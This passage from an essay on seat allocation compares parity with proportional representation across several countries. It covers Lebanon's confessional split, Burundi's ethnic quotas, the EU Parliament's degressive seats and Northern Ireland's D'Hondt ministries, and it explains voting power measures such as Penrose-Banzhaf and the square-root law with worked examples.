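| 2022 voter rolls (estimate above) | 36% | Equal | 1.40 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Statistics Lebanon, cited in 2023 | 30.5% | Equal | 1.64 | 0.72 | 2.3 |

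The European Union Agency for Asylum's (EUAA) *Country overview* puts Christians at 32.4 per cent of the population, which would make their ratio 1.54. Their share is higher on the voter rolls than in the population estimates, probably in part because the rolls include emigrants. Mohamad Chamseddine's *الانتخابات النيابيّة اللبنانيّة 2026* ("The 2026 Lebanese parliamentary elections", 2025) reports that 53.1 per cent of the voters who registered abroad in 2022 were Christian.

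Lebanon's 2017 election law provided six seats for voters abroad, again divided equally between Christians and Muslims, but parliament suspended the plan for the 2022 election. An equal split would have been close to proportional among these voters, with a ratio of 0.94 for Christians, which shows that the same rule can be much closer to proportional for one electorate than for another.

The difference in weight is also visible in party results, though less clearly. In 2022, Hezbollah, a Shia party with its own armed force, won 15 seats with about 356,000 preferential votes. The Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, won 18 seats with about 203,000. Some of this gap comes from where the parties ran candidates and which allies they supported, rather than from reserved seats.

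### Does the split protect Christians?

The best argument for the split is that it guarantees a shrinking minority the same share of seats however small it becomes. Under proportional representation, Christians would have around 40 seats today and could expect fewer if the trend continued, so they would have reason to treat birth rates and every grant of citizenship as threats. With half the seats guaranteed, they have less to fear from such changes.

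Supporters also credit the split with helping to end a fifteen-year war. Equal seats were part of the settlement, but the accord also moved power from the Christian president to the cabinet and widened the roles of the Muslim prime minister and speaker. The fighting continued after the members signed. General Michel Aoun, who led a rival government in the Christian part of Beirut, rejected the accord, and Syrian forces drove him out in October 1990. It is reasonable to think that Muslim leaders would have been less willing to settle without a change to the old ratio. But these events can't show that the halves had to be exactly equal, or that equal seats would have ended the war without Syrian force.

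Equal seats did not reassure many Christians at first. Large numbers of them abstained from the 1992 election, the first under the new rule, because they objected to voting before Syrian troops withdrew. Christians still got their 64 seats, but with so many abstaining, the result is poor evidence that the community consented.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because an ordinary law needs only a simple majority and Lebanon has no double majority rule. A single Christian deputy who voted with all the Muslim deputies could give them the 65 votes they need.

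On 9 March 2026, with Israel and Hezbollah at war, Lebanon's parliament voted to postpone the 10 May election by two years and extend its own term. Annahar's *Lebanese parliament approves two-year term extension amid political tensions* (2026) reports 76 votes in favour, 41 against and four abstentions. The main Christian parties, the Lebanese Forces, Kataeb and the Free Patriotic Movement, voted against. They accepted a delay until the war ended, but not necessarily one of two years, according to Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years* (2026).

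There are only 64 Muslim members, so at least twelve of the 76 votes in favour must have come from Christians. The main Christian parties lost because the Christian half did not vote as a bloc, so reserving half the seats for Christians did not give those parties a veto. One can see this as a failure of the guarantee or as a sign of healthy politics across religious lines.

International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026) adds that the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws and elections, unanimously rejected appeals against the extension on 7 April. The chamber elected in 2022 is now due to sit until May 2028. By October 2026 there was talk of a further extension to 2030, though Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030* (2026) found no decision or political agreement on it.

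### Which of Lebanon's problems come from the split?

The unequal weight of votes follows directly from the split. Better district boundaries could reduce some of the extremes, but not the overall gap.

Another direct drawback is that the system ties seats to a set list of communities. Candidates have to stand for a seat reserved for their registered community, even if their politics have nothing to do with religion. Lebanon recognises eighteen communities but has only eleven kinds of seat. Six small Christian churches share one seat, and Jews and Ismailis have none. The list can change only if parliament agrees, as it did in 1992 when Alawites received their first two seats.

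Critics also argue that the system gives leaders a reason not to hold a census. It does, because a census would put an official number on the gap and reopen the division of seats within each half, where the constitution promises proportion. Druze leaders, for example, could lose seats to Sunnis and Shias even if Christians kept all of theirs. But the equal split can't have caused the lack of a census, because Lebanon had already gone 57 years without one when the members met at Taif. If anything, parity should have made a census a little safer, because the size of each half no longer depended on the result. That Lebanon still hasn't held one suggests that leaders expect a count to create pressure for change whatever the constitution guarantees.

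Much of Lebanon's political paralysis has causes other than the fixed split. Parliament left the presidency vacant for 26 months before electing Joseph Aoun on 9 January 2025 with 99 of 128 votes, according to EUAA's *Political and economic developments*. A candidate needs two thirds of the votes to win in the first round, and in practice two thirds of the members must attend later rounds. Any 43 members, whatever their religion, can therefore prevent an election by staying away. Reserving the post for a Maronite narrows the choice of candidates, but the power to block comes from the voting rule and would be the same if seats were allocated in proportion to each group's population.

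The cabinet has a similar problem. When ministers can't reach consensus, two thirds of them must approve decisions on the budget, war and peace, and senior appointments, as well as election laws. A government also falls if it loses more than a third of its members. In a cabinet of 24, nine ministers can block a budget, or resign and bring down the government. These nine could come from the Christian half, the Muslim half, or both.

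Militias and foreign powers have also shaped Lebanon's politics, and no division of seats could have settled their influence. Hezbollah's bloc had 13 members in March 2026, about a tenth of parliament, but the group's ability to fight a war with Israel did not depend on how many seats it held. Syria's troops shaped the first election after the civil war, and the war with Israel was the official reason for cancelling the 2026 election. Chamseddine attributes the earlier election delay, from 2013 to 2018, to disagreement over a new election law and other political factors. Reserved seats probably made that law harder to negotiate, because moving a district boundary can change which community's voters choose another community's members, but they were not the only obstacle.

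Belgium also uses an equal split between groups that it avoids counting, but the consequences are milder. Belgium's federal parity rule covers only the cabinet, so it does not make votes for the lower house unequal, and the two language groups are closer in size than Lebanon's Christians and Muslims. Lebanon applies parity to the legislature, where it affects the weight of every vote, so Lebanese Muslims give up more for parity than Dutch speakers do. Lebanon also lacks the double majority that Belgium requires for special laws, so Lebanese Christians have a less secure veto than French speakers have over those laws.

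## How are seats shared in proportion, and what rules lie between proportion and parity?

The Belgian and Lebanese constitutions both call for seats in proportion to population, Belgium's between electoral districts and Lebanon's between the communities within each half of parliament. Neither country can achieve exact proportion, because seats can't be divided. Suppose four groups make up 70, 21, 6 and 3 per cent of a population and share 20 seats. Exact proportion would give them 14, 4.2, 1.2 and 0.6 seats. How these fractions are rounded determines whether the smallest group gets one seat or none.

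### Three ways to deal with the fractions

Under largest remainders, the method Belgium uses for the Chamber, each group first gets the whole number of seats in its proportional share: 14, 4, 1 and 0. The one seat left over goes to the smallest group, which has the largest remainder, 0.6, so the final split is 14, 4, 1 and 1.

This method always leaves each group less than a full seat away from its exact share, but a group can lose a seat when the body grows. If the same four groups shared 26 seats, the 6 per cent group would get two. With 27 seats it would get only one, because the other three groups would all have larger fractions, even though its own would rise from 0.56 to 0.62. Mathematicians call this the Alabama paradox, because calculations made after the 1880 census showed that Alabama would lose a seat if the US House of Representatives grew.

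D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë avoid the paradox by handing out seats one at a time. D'Hondt divides each group's share by the number of seats it already has plus one, and the group with the highest result takes the next seat. A group's divisors are therefore 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sainte-Laguë uses the divisors 1, 3, 5 and so on instead, so a group's result falls faster once it has its first seat.

| | 70% | 21% | 6% | 3% |
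|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt: after 19 seats | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim to the next seat | 70 ÷ 15 = 4.67 | 21 ÷ 5 = 4.20 | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |
| Sainte-Laguë: after 16 seats | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim to the next seat | 70 ÷ 25 = 2.80 | 21 ÷ 7 = 3 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |

D'Hondt gives the last seat to the largest group, for a result of 15, 4, 1 and 0. Sainte-Laguë gives the 17th and 18th seats to the 21 and 3 per cent groups and the last two to the largest group, so the result is again 14, 4, 1 and 1. The smallest group is sure of a seat once the body has 18 seats under Sainte-Laguë, or 33 under D'Hondt.

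This happens because D'Hondt in effect rounds every share down, while Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole number. Losing the fraction matters little to a group due 14.9 seats, but it leaves a group due 0.9 with none. Pooling does not necessarily help the smallest group. If the three smaller groups stood together as one group of 30 per cent, D'Hondt would give them six seats instead of five. But if they then divided those six by D'Hondt, the extra seat would go to the 21 per cent group, and the smallest would still have none.

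The problem can also affect larger groups. Hine works through an election for five seats in which a minority party wins 12.5 per cent of the votes. The party gets a seat under largest remainders and Sainte-Laguë, but not under D'Hondt or a modified Sainte-Laguë that starts with a divisor of 1.4 instead of 1, which makes a first seat harder to win. The 3 per cent group would also lose its seat in the 20-seat body under this modified rule.

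Germany stopped using D'Hondt for federal parliamentary elections in 1987, mainly because it disadvantaged smaller parties, according to the federal election authority (Bundeswahlleiterin) in *Distribution of seats according to d'Hondt*. The country switched to largest remainders, and has used Sainte-Laguë since 2009.

The case for D'Hondt is that it protects majorities. Kotanidis (2024), in *Understanding the d'Hondt method*, writes that an absolute majority of votes always produces an absolute majority of seats. This is true only when the number of seats is odd (two groups of 51 and 49 per cent would share two seats equally), but other methods can deny a majority group most of the seats even then. If groups of 52, 24 and 24 per cent share three seats, largest remainders and Sainte-Laguë give them one each, so the majority can be outvoted two to one, while D'Hondt gives the majority two.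 Protecting the majority matters in a parliament that has to keep a government in office, but it is a weaker reason for excluding a small group from a body that only gives advice.

Kotanidis adds that Victor d'Hondt, a Belgian lawyer, developed the method in the 1880s partly to accommodate his country's language groups. It works well enough for two large groups but is a poor way to ensure that a very small group gets a seat.

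### Ministries in Northern Ireland

Because D'Hondt fills seats in order, it can also settle who chooses first when some posts are more attractive than others. The political groups in the European Parliament share out committee chairs this way, and parties in Northern Ireland use it to divide most of the ministries in the Executive, the joint government created by the 1998 peace agreement.

Northern Ireland uses D'Hondt to share out ministries, based on parties' seats in the Assembly rather than their votes. At the 2022 election, Sinn Féin (Irish nationalist) won 27 of the 90 seats, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP, unionist) 25, Alliance (neither) 17, the Ulster Unionists nine and the SDLP (nationalist) eight. When the parties formed an Executive in February 2024, D'Hondt gave Sinn Féin three of seven ministries, the DUP two, and Alliance and the Ulster Unionists one each. The SDLP got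 none and went into opposition. Under Sainte-Laguë it would have had one ministry and Sinn Féin two, so here too the choice of formula decided whether the smallest of the five parties was included. The Assembly fills an eighth ministry, justice, by a vote that needs support from both unionists and nationalists, and it chose the leader of Alliance.

The rule at the head of the Executive is parity. Sinn Féin nominated the first minister and the DUP the deputy first minister, who have equal powers despite their titles. This split is close to proportional between the two communities, since 45.7 per cent of people in the 2021 census were Catholic or had a Catholic upbringing and 43.5 per cent had a Protestant or other Christian background. It is far from proportional for everyone else, as Alliance held almost a fifth of the assembly's seats but had no claim to either post.

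Neither first minister can stay in office without the other. Northern Ireland went without a full Executive for three years after Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness resigned in January 2017, and for two years after the DUP's Paul Givan resigned in February 2022. Changing how the parties share the other ministries would not have prevented this, because either party could still have brought down the Executive by leaving the joint office.

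### A guaranteed minimum

In the 20-seat example, parity would give each group five seats. The representation ratio would be 0.36 for the largest group and 8.33 for the smallest, and the other three groups, with 30 per cent of the population between them, would hold three quarters of the seats. Few people would defend that in a parliament, but many would object to leaving the smallest group without a seat. Several rules lie between parity and proportion.

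The mildest rule between proportion and parity is to guarantee every group a minimum and share the remaining seats in proportion. If the minimum is one seat, D'Hondt's result changes to 14, 4, 1 and 1. If it is two, the two smallest groups get two each and the other two share the remaining 16, which gives 12, 4, 2 and 2 by largest remainders.

Slovenia guarantees one seat in its 90-member National Assembly to its Italian minority and one to its Hungarian minority. In the 2002 census, about 0.1 per cent of the population declared themselves Italian and 0.3 per cent Hungarian, so their shares of the seats are roughly 10 and 3.5 times their shares of the population. Those ratios are high, but the guarantee uses only two seats. Members of these minorities vote twice, once for their own representative and once for a party. Hine reports that Slovenia's Constitutional Court accepted this arrangement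 in 1998, with some reservations about how voters register.

Montenegro's attempt fared worse. A 2006 law would have given one seat to each minority with 1 to 5 per cent of the population and three to each with more than 5 per cent, but the Constitutional Court struck down these provisions for breaching equality between citizens. One judge dissented, arguing that special measures to get minorities into parliament aim at equality and so can't count as discrimination. The law was also flawed because a group growing from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent would have tripled its seats.

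Germany exempts the parties of small minorities from the rule that a party needs 5 per cent of the vote. They must still win enough votes for a seat, so a very small group may get none. Where several bodies follow one another, small groups could instead take turns holding a seat.

### Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

Degressive proportionality changes the allocation for groups of every size, giving larger groups more seats but fewer per head, whereas a minimum helps only the groups that would otherwise fall below it. The treaty that governs the European Parliament gives each member state between six and 96 seats and limits the Parliament to 750 members plus the president. In its latest decision on the seats, the European Council (2023), which brings together the national leaders, applies the degressive rule before rounding, since rounding can break this rule for two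 states of similar size.

For the 2024–2029 term, the decision divides 720 seats. Germany has 96, France 81, Italy 76, Spain 61 and Poland 53, while Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta have six each. Germany has about 84 million people, or 875,000 per member. Malta has just over half a million, or about 90,000 per member, so a Maltese citizen has nearly ten times as much representation as a German one. Under exact proportion, Germany would have around 135 seats and Malta one.

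The definition leaves many possible allocations open, and governments have so far settled the numbers by negotiation. The European Council asked the parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026, and an updated allocation by the end of 2027 if possible. One candidate is the "power compromise", which amendments collected in Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* describe. As a formula, a state with population *p* gets

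*b* + *p*^*c* ÷ *d*

seats, where *b* is a base number that is the same for all, *c* sets how strongly population counts, and *d* makes the total come out right. With *b* at zero and *c* at one, this is plain proportion. With *c* at zero, population has no effect and the result is parity. Anything in between is a compromise, including the square-root rule (*b* at zero, *c* at one half), which comes from the theory of voting power.

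If each group in the 20-seat example gets two base seats and the other 12 are shared in proportion to population, the four groups are due 10.4, 4.52, 2.72 and 2.36 seats. The largest-remainder method rounds these to 10, 5, 3 and 2.

| Rule | 70% | 21% | 6% | 3% | Ratio, largest | Ratio, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Largest remainders or Sainte-Laguë | 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
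| Minimum of two seats | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.86 | 3.33 |
| Two base seats, the rest by population | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.33 |
| Parity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 8.33 |

With ten of the 20 seats, the largest group no longer has a majority, even though it makes up 70 per cent of the population. This problem does not arise in the European Parliament, because no state has close to a majority of the EU's population. Degressive proportionality is therefore easier to accept among 27 states than in a country with one dominant group.

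Degressive proportionality still makes votes unequal. *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), an analysis for the European Parliament, proposes to keep the states' degressive shares but restore equality between voters across the Union through "proportional completion". This would adjust the parties' totals so that votes count equally towards a party's strength, even where they do not count equally towards a country's.

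### Set shares in Cyprus and Burundi

Some constitutions simply name the shares. These examples give the minority more than its share of the population, though only Burundi's Senate goes as far as parity:

| Body | Population | Seats | Ratio, larger group | Ratio, smaller group | Gap per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, House of Representatives (1960) | About 77% Greek, 18% Turkish | 70 / 30 | 0.91 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
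| Burundi, National Assembly | About 85% Hutu, 14% Tutsi | 60 / 40 | 0.71 | 2.86 | 4.0 |
| Burundi, Senate | The same | 50 / 50 | 0.59 | 3.57 | 6.1 |

The Burundian figures leave aside a few seats for the Twa, a third group with about 1 per cent of the population.

Cyprus's constitution gave Greek Cypriots 35 seats in parliament and Turkish Cypriots 15, and applied the same 70/30 ratio to ministers and the civil service. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members. Turkish Cypriot members used this rule to block a tax law in 1961, partly because the government was slow to apply the ratio in the civil service. In November 1963, President Makarios proposed thirteen changes, including abolishing the separate majorities and replacing the 70/30 ratio in the civil service with population shares. Fighting broke out in December, and Turkish Cypriots left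 the joint institutions. The two sides disagree about whether the Turkish Cypriots withdrew or were driven out.

*Do Multicultural Democracies Really Require PR?* (Stojanović, 2006) lists Cyprus (1960 to 1963) among the failures of power-sharing. The House still has the same ratio of seats, with Greek Cypriots filling 56 of the 80 and the other 24 left empty for Turkish Cypriots. The failure is weak evidence against overrepresentation itself, because the sharpest conflicts were about vetoes, separate town councils and jobs, and many on both sides had never wanted a shared state.

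Burundi's quotas came out of a civil war that began after Tutsi officers killed the country's first elected Hutu president in 1993. Hutu parties wanted majority rule and an army that Tutsis did not control, while Tutsi parties wanted a guarantee against permanent exclusion. In *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi*, Raffoul and Ndayiragije sum up the 2000 Arusha bargain as "security for the minority and democracy for the majority".

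Hutu and Tutsi voters in Burundi choose among the same party lists. The lists for the assembly are fixed, and at most two of any three successive candidates may come from the same group. If the result misses the 60/40 split, the electoral commission appoints extra members. After the 2025 election, the assembly had 100 elected members and 11 appointed ones, according to International IDEA (2025). Tutsi negotiators had wanted each group to elect its own members, because they feared that mixed lists would produce Tutsi members whom other Tutsis did not trust. Hutu negotiators and the mediators refused, and the mediators argued that separate elections would deepen the division.

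Events have supported both sides of that argument. Egmont (2023), a research institute in Brussels, found that ethnic appeals had largely disappeared from campaigns and that Burundi had seen no large-scale violence between the groups since 2005. But the ruling party, the CNDD-FDD, which grew out of a Hutu rebel movement, learned to fill the Tutsi quota with its own members. After the 2020 election, 39 of its 86 assembly members were Tutsi. Members who defied the party could lose their seats, and an informal circle of Hutu former commanders made the party's main decisions.

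The 2005 constitution required a two-thirds majority for decisions in the assembly, so the Tutsi members, with 40 per cent of the seats, could block any of them. The 2018 constitution removed that requirement for ordinary laws, so Tutsis kept their seats but lost the veto that had made those seats valuable.

Like Lebanon, Burundi meant its rule to be temporary, but its 2018 constitution set a timetable for review, giving the Senate five years to evaluate the quotas and recommend ending or extending them. The Senate began public hearings in July 2023 and had two years to report. By then one party controlled the decision, because the CNDD-FDD had won every contested seat in both houses in the 2025 elections (Human Rights Watch, *Bye-bye Arusha Accords as Burundi solidifies one-party rule*, 2025).

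The quotas were still in place that November, when the foreign minister told a UN committee that the constitution provided for 60 per cent Hutu and 40 per cent Tutsi in parliament. According to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Commend Burundi* (2025), a committee member cited reports that 90 per cent of the security forces were Hutu, although half should be Tutsi. The delegation disputed this. It also defended leaving ethnicity out of the census, saying that such counts had served to divide people. Without them, nobody can say how far the quotas now differ from each group's share of the population.

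### An equal chamber beside a proportional one

A country can also use both principles by giving each its own chamber. Suppose the four groups hold 14, 4, 1 and 1 seats in one chamber and five each in the other, and a law needs 11 votes in each chamber. If members vote as blocs, the largest group controls the first chamber but needs two of the other groups in the second. The three smaller groups together control the second chamber but have only six votes in the first. This arrangement avoids having to settle on a single ratio and prevents either side from passing a law alone, but it also lets either side block any law.

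This works only if the equal chamber has real power. Switzerland is one of the few democracies where both chambers have equal power over legislation. The cantons, the units of the federation, have seats in the National Council in proportion to their population. In the Council of States, twenty cantons have two seats each and six have one, whatever their size. Stojanović explains that in 1848 the Council of States served to overrepresent Catholics, who were concentrated in some of the smaller cantons, against a Protestant majority in the National Council. But the chambers sit together to elect the federal government, and each member has one vote, so the larger, proportional chamber dominates.

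Equal seats for cantons have barely affected the balance between languages. Between 1979 and 2007, German speakers made up 73.1 per cent of Swiss citizens and held 72.2 per cent of the seats in the Council of States. French speakers had 20.5 per cent of the citizens and 21.7 per cent of the seats, and Italian speakers 4.3 per cent of both. Stojanović calls this an accident of history and demography. If Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, had remained two cantons, as it was from 1798 to 1803, Italian speakers would have had twice as many seats.

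In Burundi's Senate, a similar accident had the opposite result. Each province elects one Hutu and one Tutsi senator, and three Twa senators join them. When the chamber had 36 elected members, the Twa held 3 of 39 seats. With only five provinces voting in 2025, International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025) counts ten elected senators and the same three Twa. The Twa, who make up about 1 per cent of the population, therefore went from 8 to 23 per cent of the seats, though their quota did not change. All 13 senators belong to the CNDD-FDD, which also controls the assembly, so the Senate provides little check on the assembly.

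## Does a share of the seats give the same share of influence?

If groups vote as blocs, a group's influence can be far greater or smaller than its share of the seats. In the ten-seat body with groups of 60 and 40 per cent, a simple majority is six votes. Moving from 6–4 to 5–5 gives the smaller group only one more seat, but it goes from having no power to having a veto.

A higher threshold does the same without moving any seats. If the 6–4 body needs seven votes to act, the larger group is one short, and the smaller group can block whatever it opposes. As long as everyone votes with their group, this body passes exactly the same proposals as the 5–5 body. The two differ once members break ranks:

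| Seats | Decision rule | Votes the larger group needs from the smaller to pass a proposal | Votes the smaller group needs from the larger to pass a proposal | Votes the smaller group needs from the larger to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | Six votes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5–5 | Six votes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6–4 | Seven votes | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6–4 | Double majority | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Parity makes it easier for the smaller group to pass its own proposals. If the aim is only to protect that group from decisions it opposes, a seven-vote threshold is enough.

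Thresholds work badly for very small groups. In a 9–1 body, the single member has a veto only under unanimity, which gives each of the other nine a veto too. A double majority, like the one in Brussels, avoids this by giving the veto to the group rather than to individual members.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf measure

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of voting power in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently arrived at the same one in 1965. As Napel (2017) explains in *Voting Power*, the measure is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which one member's vote changes the result. If all combinations are equally likely, this share is the member's chance of being decisive.

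Suppose that blocs of 5, 3 and 2 seats need six votes to pass a proposal. For each bloc, the other two can vote in four ways:

- The bloc of five decides the result in three of the four cases, all except the one where both of the others vote against. Its power is 3/4.
- The bloc of three decides only when the bloc of five votes for and the bloc of two against, so its power is 1/4.
- The bloc of two decides only when the bloc of five votes for and the bloc of three against, so its power is also 1/4.

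Dividing each figure by their total gives relative power of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The middle group has 30 per cent of the seats but no more influence than the group with 20 per cent. If one seat moved from the largest group to the smallest, making the split 4, 3 and 3, any two groups would have a majority and all three would have equal power.

Proportional seats can produce equal power by themselves. In Napel's example, members with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes have the same power, because each needs exactly one ally to form a majority. This supports Lijphart's view that parity is mainly a remedy for societies with a majority group.

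Overrepresentation doesn't guarantee any power. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that Luxembourg had a vote but no influence in the council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972. It had one of the 17 votes, far more than its share of the population. But the other five countries had two or four votes each, so the votes they cast for a proposal always added up to an even number. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, and Luxembourg's vote could have decided the outcome only if the others had cast exactly 11.

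Petróczy studies the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. When decisions need a simple majority, it has 23.26 per cent of the relative power. At a threshold of 58 per cent, this falls to 16.93 per cent, close to its share of the votes. But the higher threshold also makes proposals harder to pass, because only 26 per cent of all possible combinations of votes can pass one, compared with about half under a simple majority.

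Relative power does not show this drawback, and Napel warns that dividing by the total also means the result can no longer be read as a probability. If two blocs can each veto any proposal, each has half of the relative power, and if ten blocs can, each has a tenth. But a bloc's vote is decisive half of the time with two blocs and once in 512 times with ten, because all nine others would have to vote in favour.

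### Penrose's square-root law

Penrose asked how much power a group's representative should have so that every person has the same influence, whatever their group. In his model, each group's members vote, and their representative casts the group's whole vote for whatever the majority wanted.

One person decides the vote inside a group only if everyone else splits evenly. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the chance of this in a large group of *n* people is about √(2 ÷ π*n*). This is roughly 8 per cent in a group of 100 and 0.8 per cent in a group of 10,000, so a member of the larger group has a tenth as much influence inside it. To give members of both groups equal influence, the larger group's representative needs ten times the power. In general, a representative's power should be proportional to the square root of the group's population.

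Under a square-root rule, groups of 60 and 40 per cent get shares of about 55 and 45 per cent, and groups of 90 and 10 per cent get 75 and 25 per cent. The rule lies between proportionality and parity, as does the degressive allocation of seats in the European Parliament.

These are shares of power, however, and giving groups the same shares of the seats produces them only roughly, and only when there are many groups and none dominates. Two blocs deciding by simple majority can't split power 55 to 45, because a bloc with 55 per cent of the seats would win every vote, just as it would with 60.

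### How much do members of a group think alike?

Penrose aimed for equal influence. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, looked for the weights that would maximise people's total satisfaction. Suppose 62 per cent of a group favour a proposal and 38 per cent oppose it. If it passes, the group's net gain is the difference, 24 per cent of its population. Each group's best weight is the average size of this net gain or loss over the questions that might come up.

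Suppose three groups have one, one and three members, and each person is equally likely to want either of two options. Proportional weights let the group of three decide everything, even when two of its members want one option and the other three people want the other. Giving each group one vote works better. If each person scores 1 for getting their preferred option and −1 otherwise, the average total is 1.75 with one vote per group and 1.5 with proportional weights. But if the largest group had seven members, the weight that gives the highest average total would be about 2.19, against 1 for each of the others, so it should decide alone.

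Barberà and Jackson then divide each group into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People within a block always agree, while separate blocks form their views independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger group contains more blocks, whose disagreements partly cancel out, so the best weights are roughly proportional to the square root of population. If every group has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. This includes the case in which each group is a single block.

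| Population shares | Best weights if people's views are independent | Best weights if whole groups move together |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 55 / 45 | 60 / 40 |
| 90 / 10 | 75 / 25 | 90 / 10 |
| 52 / 24 / 24 | 42 / 29 / 29 | 52 / 24 / 24 |

The two sets of weights lead to very different results for the three groups in the last row. With weights of 42, 29 and 29, any two groups can win together, so each group effectively has one vote. With 52, 24 and 24, the largest group decides everything. In this model, a minority doesn't deserve extra weight just because its members all agree, since the larger group's unity counts too and it has more people.

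### When would equal weights be best?

In Barberà and Jackson's model, a group's weight is its population multiplied by its average margin and by how much its members care about the result. For groups of 60 and 40 per cent, equal weights are best if the smaller group's members care 1.5 times as much or its average margin is 1.5 times as large, for example if it typically divides 65 to 35 and the larger group 60 to 40. For groups of 90 and 10 per cent, the factor must be nine, as when the smaller group divides 95 to 5 and the larger 55 to 45. A minority may be that united about the language of its schools, but probably not about taxes.

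Another argument for equal weights is that winning matters more to people who rarely win. If the two groups vote as blocs and form their views independently, the larger group in the 6–4 body always gets its way. The smaller group gets its way 50 per cent of the time, because it agrees with the larger one on half of the proposals. At 5–5, each gets its way 75 per cent of the time, counting a blocked proposal as a success for those who opposed it. Parity therefore lowers the success rate of 60 per cent of the people by 25 percentage points and raises that of the other 40 per cent by the same amount. This increases total satisfaction only if going from 50 to 75 per cent adds more than 1.5 times as much satisfaction per person as going from 75 to 100. With groups of 90 and 10 per cent, it would have to add more than nine times as much.

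*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to any number of groups, assuming that members of a group tend to agree. Proportional weights are best if every extra success is worth the same, and degressive weights are best if each is worth less than the last. The paper also shows that equal weights are best if the only aim is to help whoever gets their way least often.

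For example, suppose one group has 55 per cent of the population, three others have 15 per cent each, and each group's members always vote together. With proportional weights, the largest group wins every time and the others get their way half of the time. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the largest group would lose only when all three others unite against it. Its success rate would fall to 87.5 per cent, while theirs would rise to 62.5 per cent. The average across the population would fall from 77.5 to 76.25 per cent. But if the value of success grows with the square root of its frequency, total satisfaction would rise by about 0.2 per cent. So a modest preference for helping frequent losers can justify some overrepresentation, but full parity between very unequal groups requires a much stronger preference.

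All these calculations treat the groups' views as independent. In a deeply divided society, two groups may want opposite things on the questions that matter most. The smaller group in a 6–4 body would then lose on all of these questions instead of half, which strengthens the case for protecting it. But parity would produce deadlock on all of them, which would favour whichever group preferred the status quo.

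### Protecting a minority through the threshold

Barberà and Jackson find that the best threshold can be worked out separately from the weights. It depends on how much people lose from a change they oppose compared with what others gain from a change they want. If the loss is *g* times the gain, the threshold should be *g* ÷ (*g* + 1) of the total weight, which is a simple majority when losses and gains are equal and two thirds when losses are twice as large.

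In one of their examples, three groups have weights of 1, 1 and 3. Under a simple majority, the largest group decides alone. Under a two-thirds threshold, it needs the support of one of the small groups, and the two small groups together can block it. The weights are proportional in both cases.

For two united groups of 60 and 40 per cent, the best threshold gives the smaller group a veto once *g* is above 1.5. For groups of 90 and 10 per cent, it does so only when *g* is above nine. Losses may well outweigh gains by 1.5 to one when a law restricts the use of a minority's language, but probably not when a body passes an ordinary budget. This difference is a good reason to require special majorities for particular subjects, as Belgium does, and to leave the seats proportional.

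Grimmett (2018) concludes in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* that politicians, informed by theory, should choose the threshold under square-root weights. That seems right for thresholds in general, since no formula can measure how much a group loses when a decision goes against it.

### Do real votes follow these models?

The square-root law depends heavily on the assumption that people vote as if they were tossing coins, which they don't. If they did, percentage margins would be much smaller in large electorates, and a state a hundred times larger would have a tenth of the margin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000. The margins shrank with population to the power of 0.16, not 0.5, so a state a hundred times larger would still have about half the margin. Other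 American and European elections also fitted the law badly.

Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts at random between states. The exponent became 0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's model predicts. So the law fails because opinion moves together across whole states and countries. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair".

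Koriyama and colleagues point out that even weak agreement within groups undermines the law. If the correlation between any two members' opinions is only 0.01, the typical margin is about 1,000 votes instead of 100 in a group of 10,000, and about 100,000 instead of 1,000 in a group of a million. The margin then grows roughly in proportion to the group's size, which calls for proportional weights. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) likewise finds that proportional weights soon do better once members of a group think alike. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) uses a model of correlated voting to derive the weights that bring a council's decisions closest to those of a referendum of everyone.

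For populations as large as Belgium's language groups, the evidence therefore favours proportional weights over square-root ones if the aim is equal influence or the greatest total satisfaction. But if each group votes as a bloc, a group with four votes against the other's six still has no power, however likely its members are to vote yes.

Napel accepts that alliances, friendships and skill in argument can matter more than the voting rule on a particular day. He replies that the measure is meant for designing rules that will apply to many future questions, before anyone knows who will ally with whom. Used this way, it can identify a group whose votes can never matter, but it poorly predicts how often a group with some power will win.

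Groups do not always vote as blocs. If all ten members of the 6–4 body vote independently, every seat has equal power, and the smaller group's four members hold 40 per cent of the total. Parity would raise this to 50 per cent. Parity takes the smaller group from no power to a veto only when groups vote as blocs, so it matters less on a panel chosen by lot, where bloc voting is less likely.

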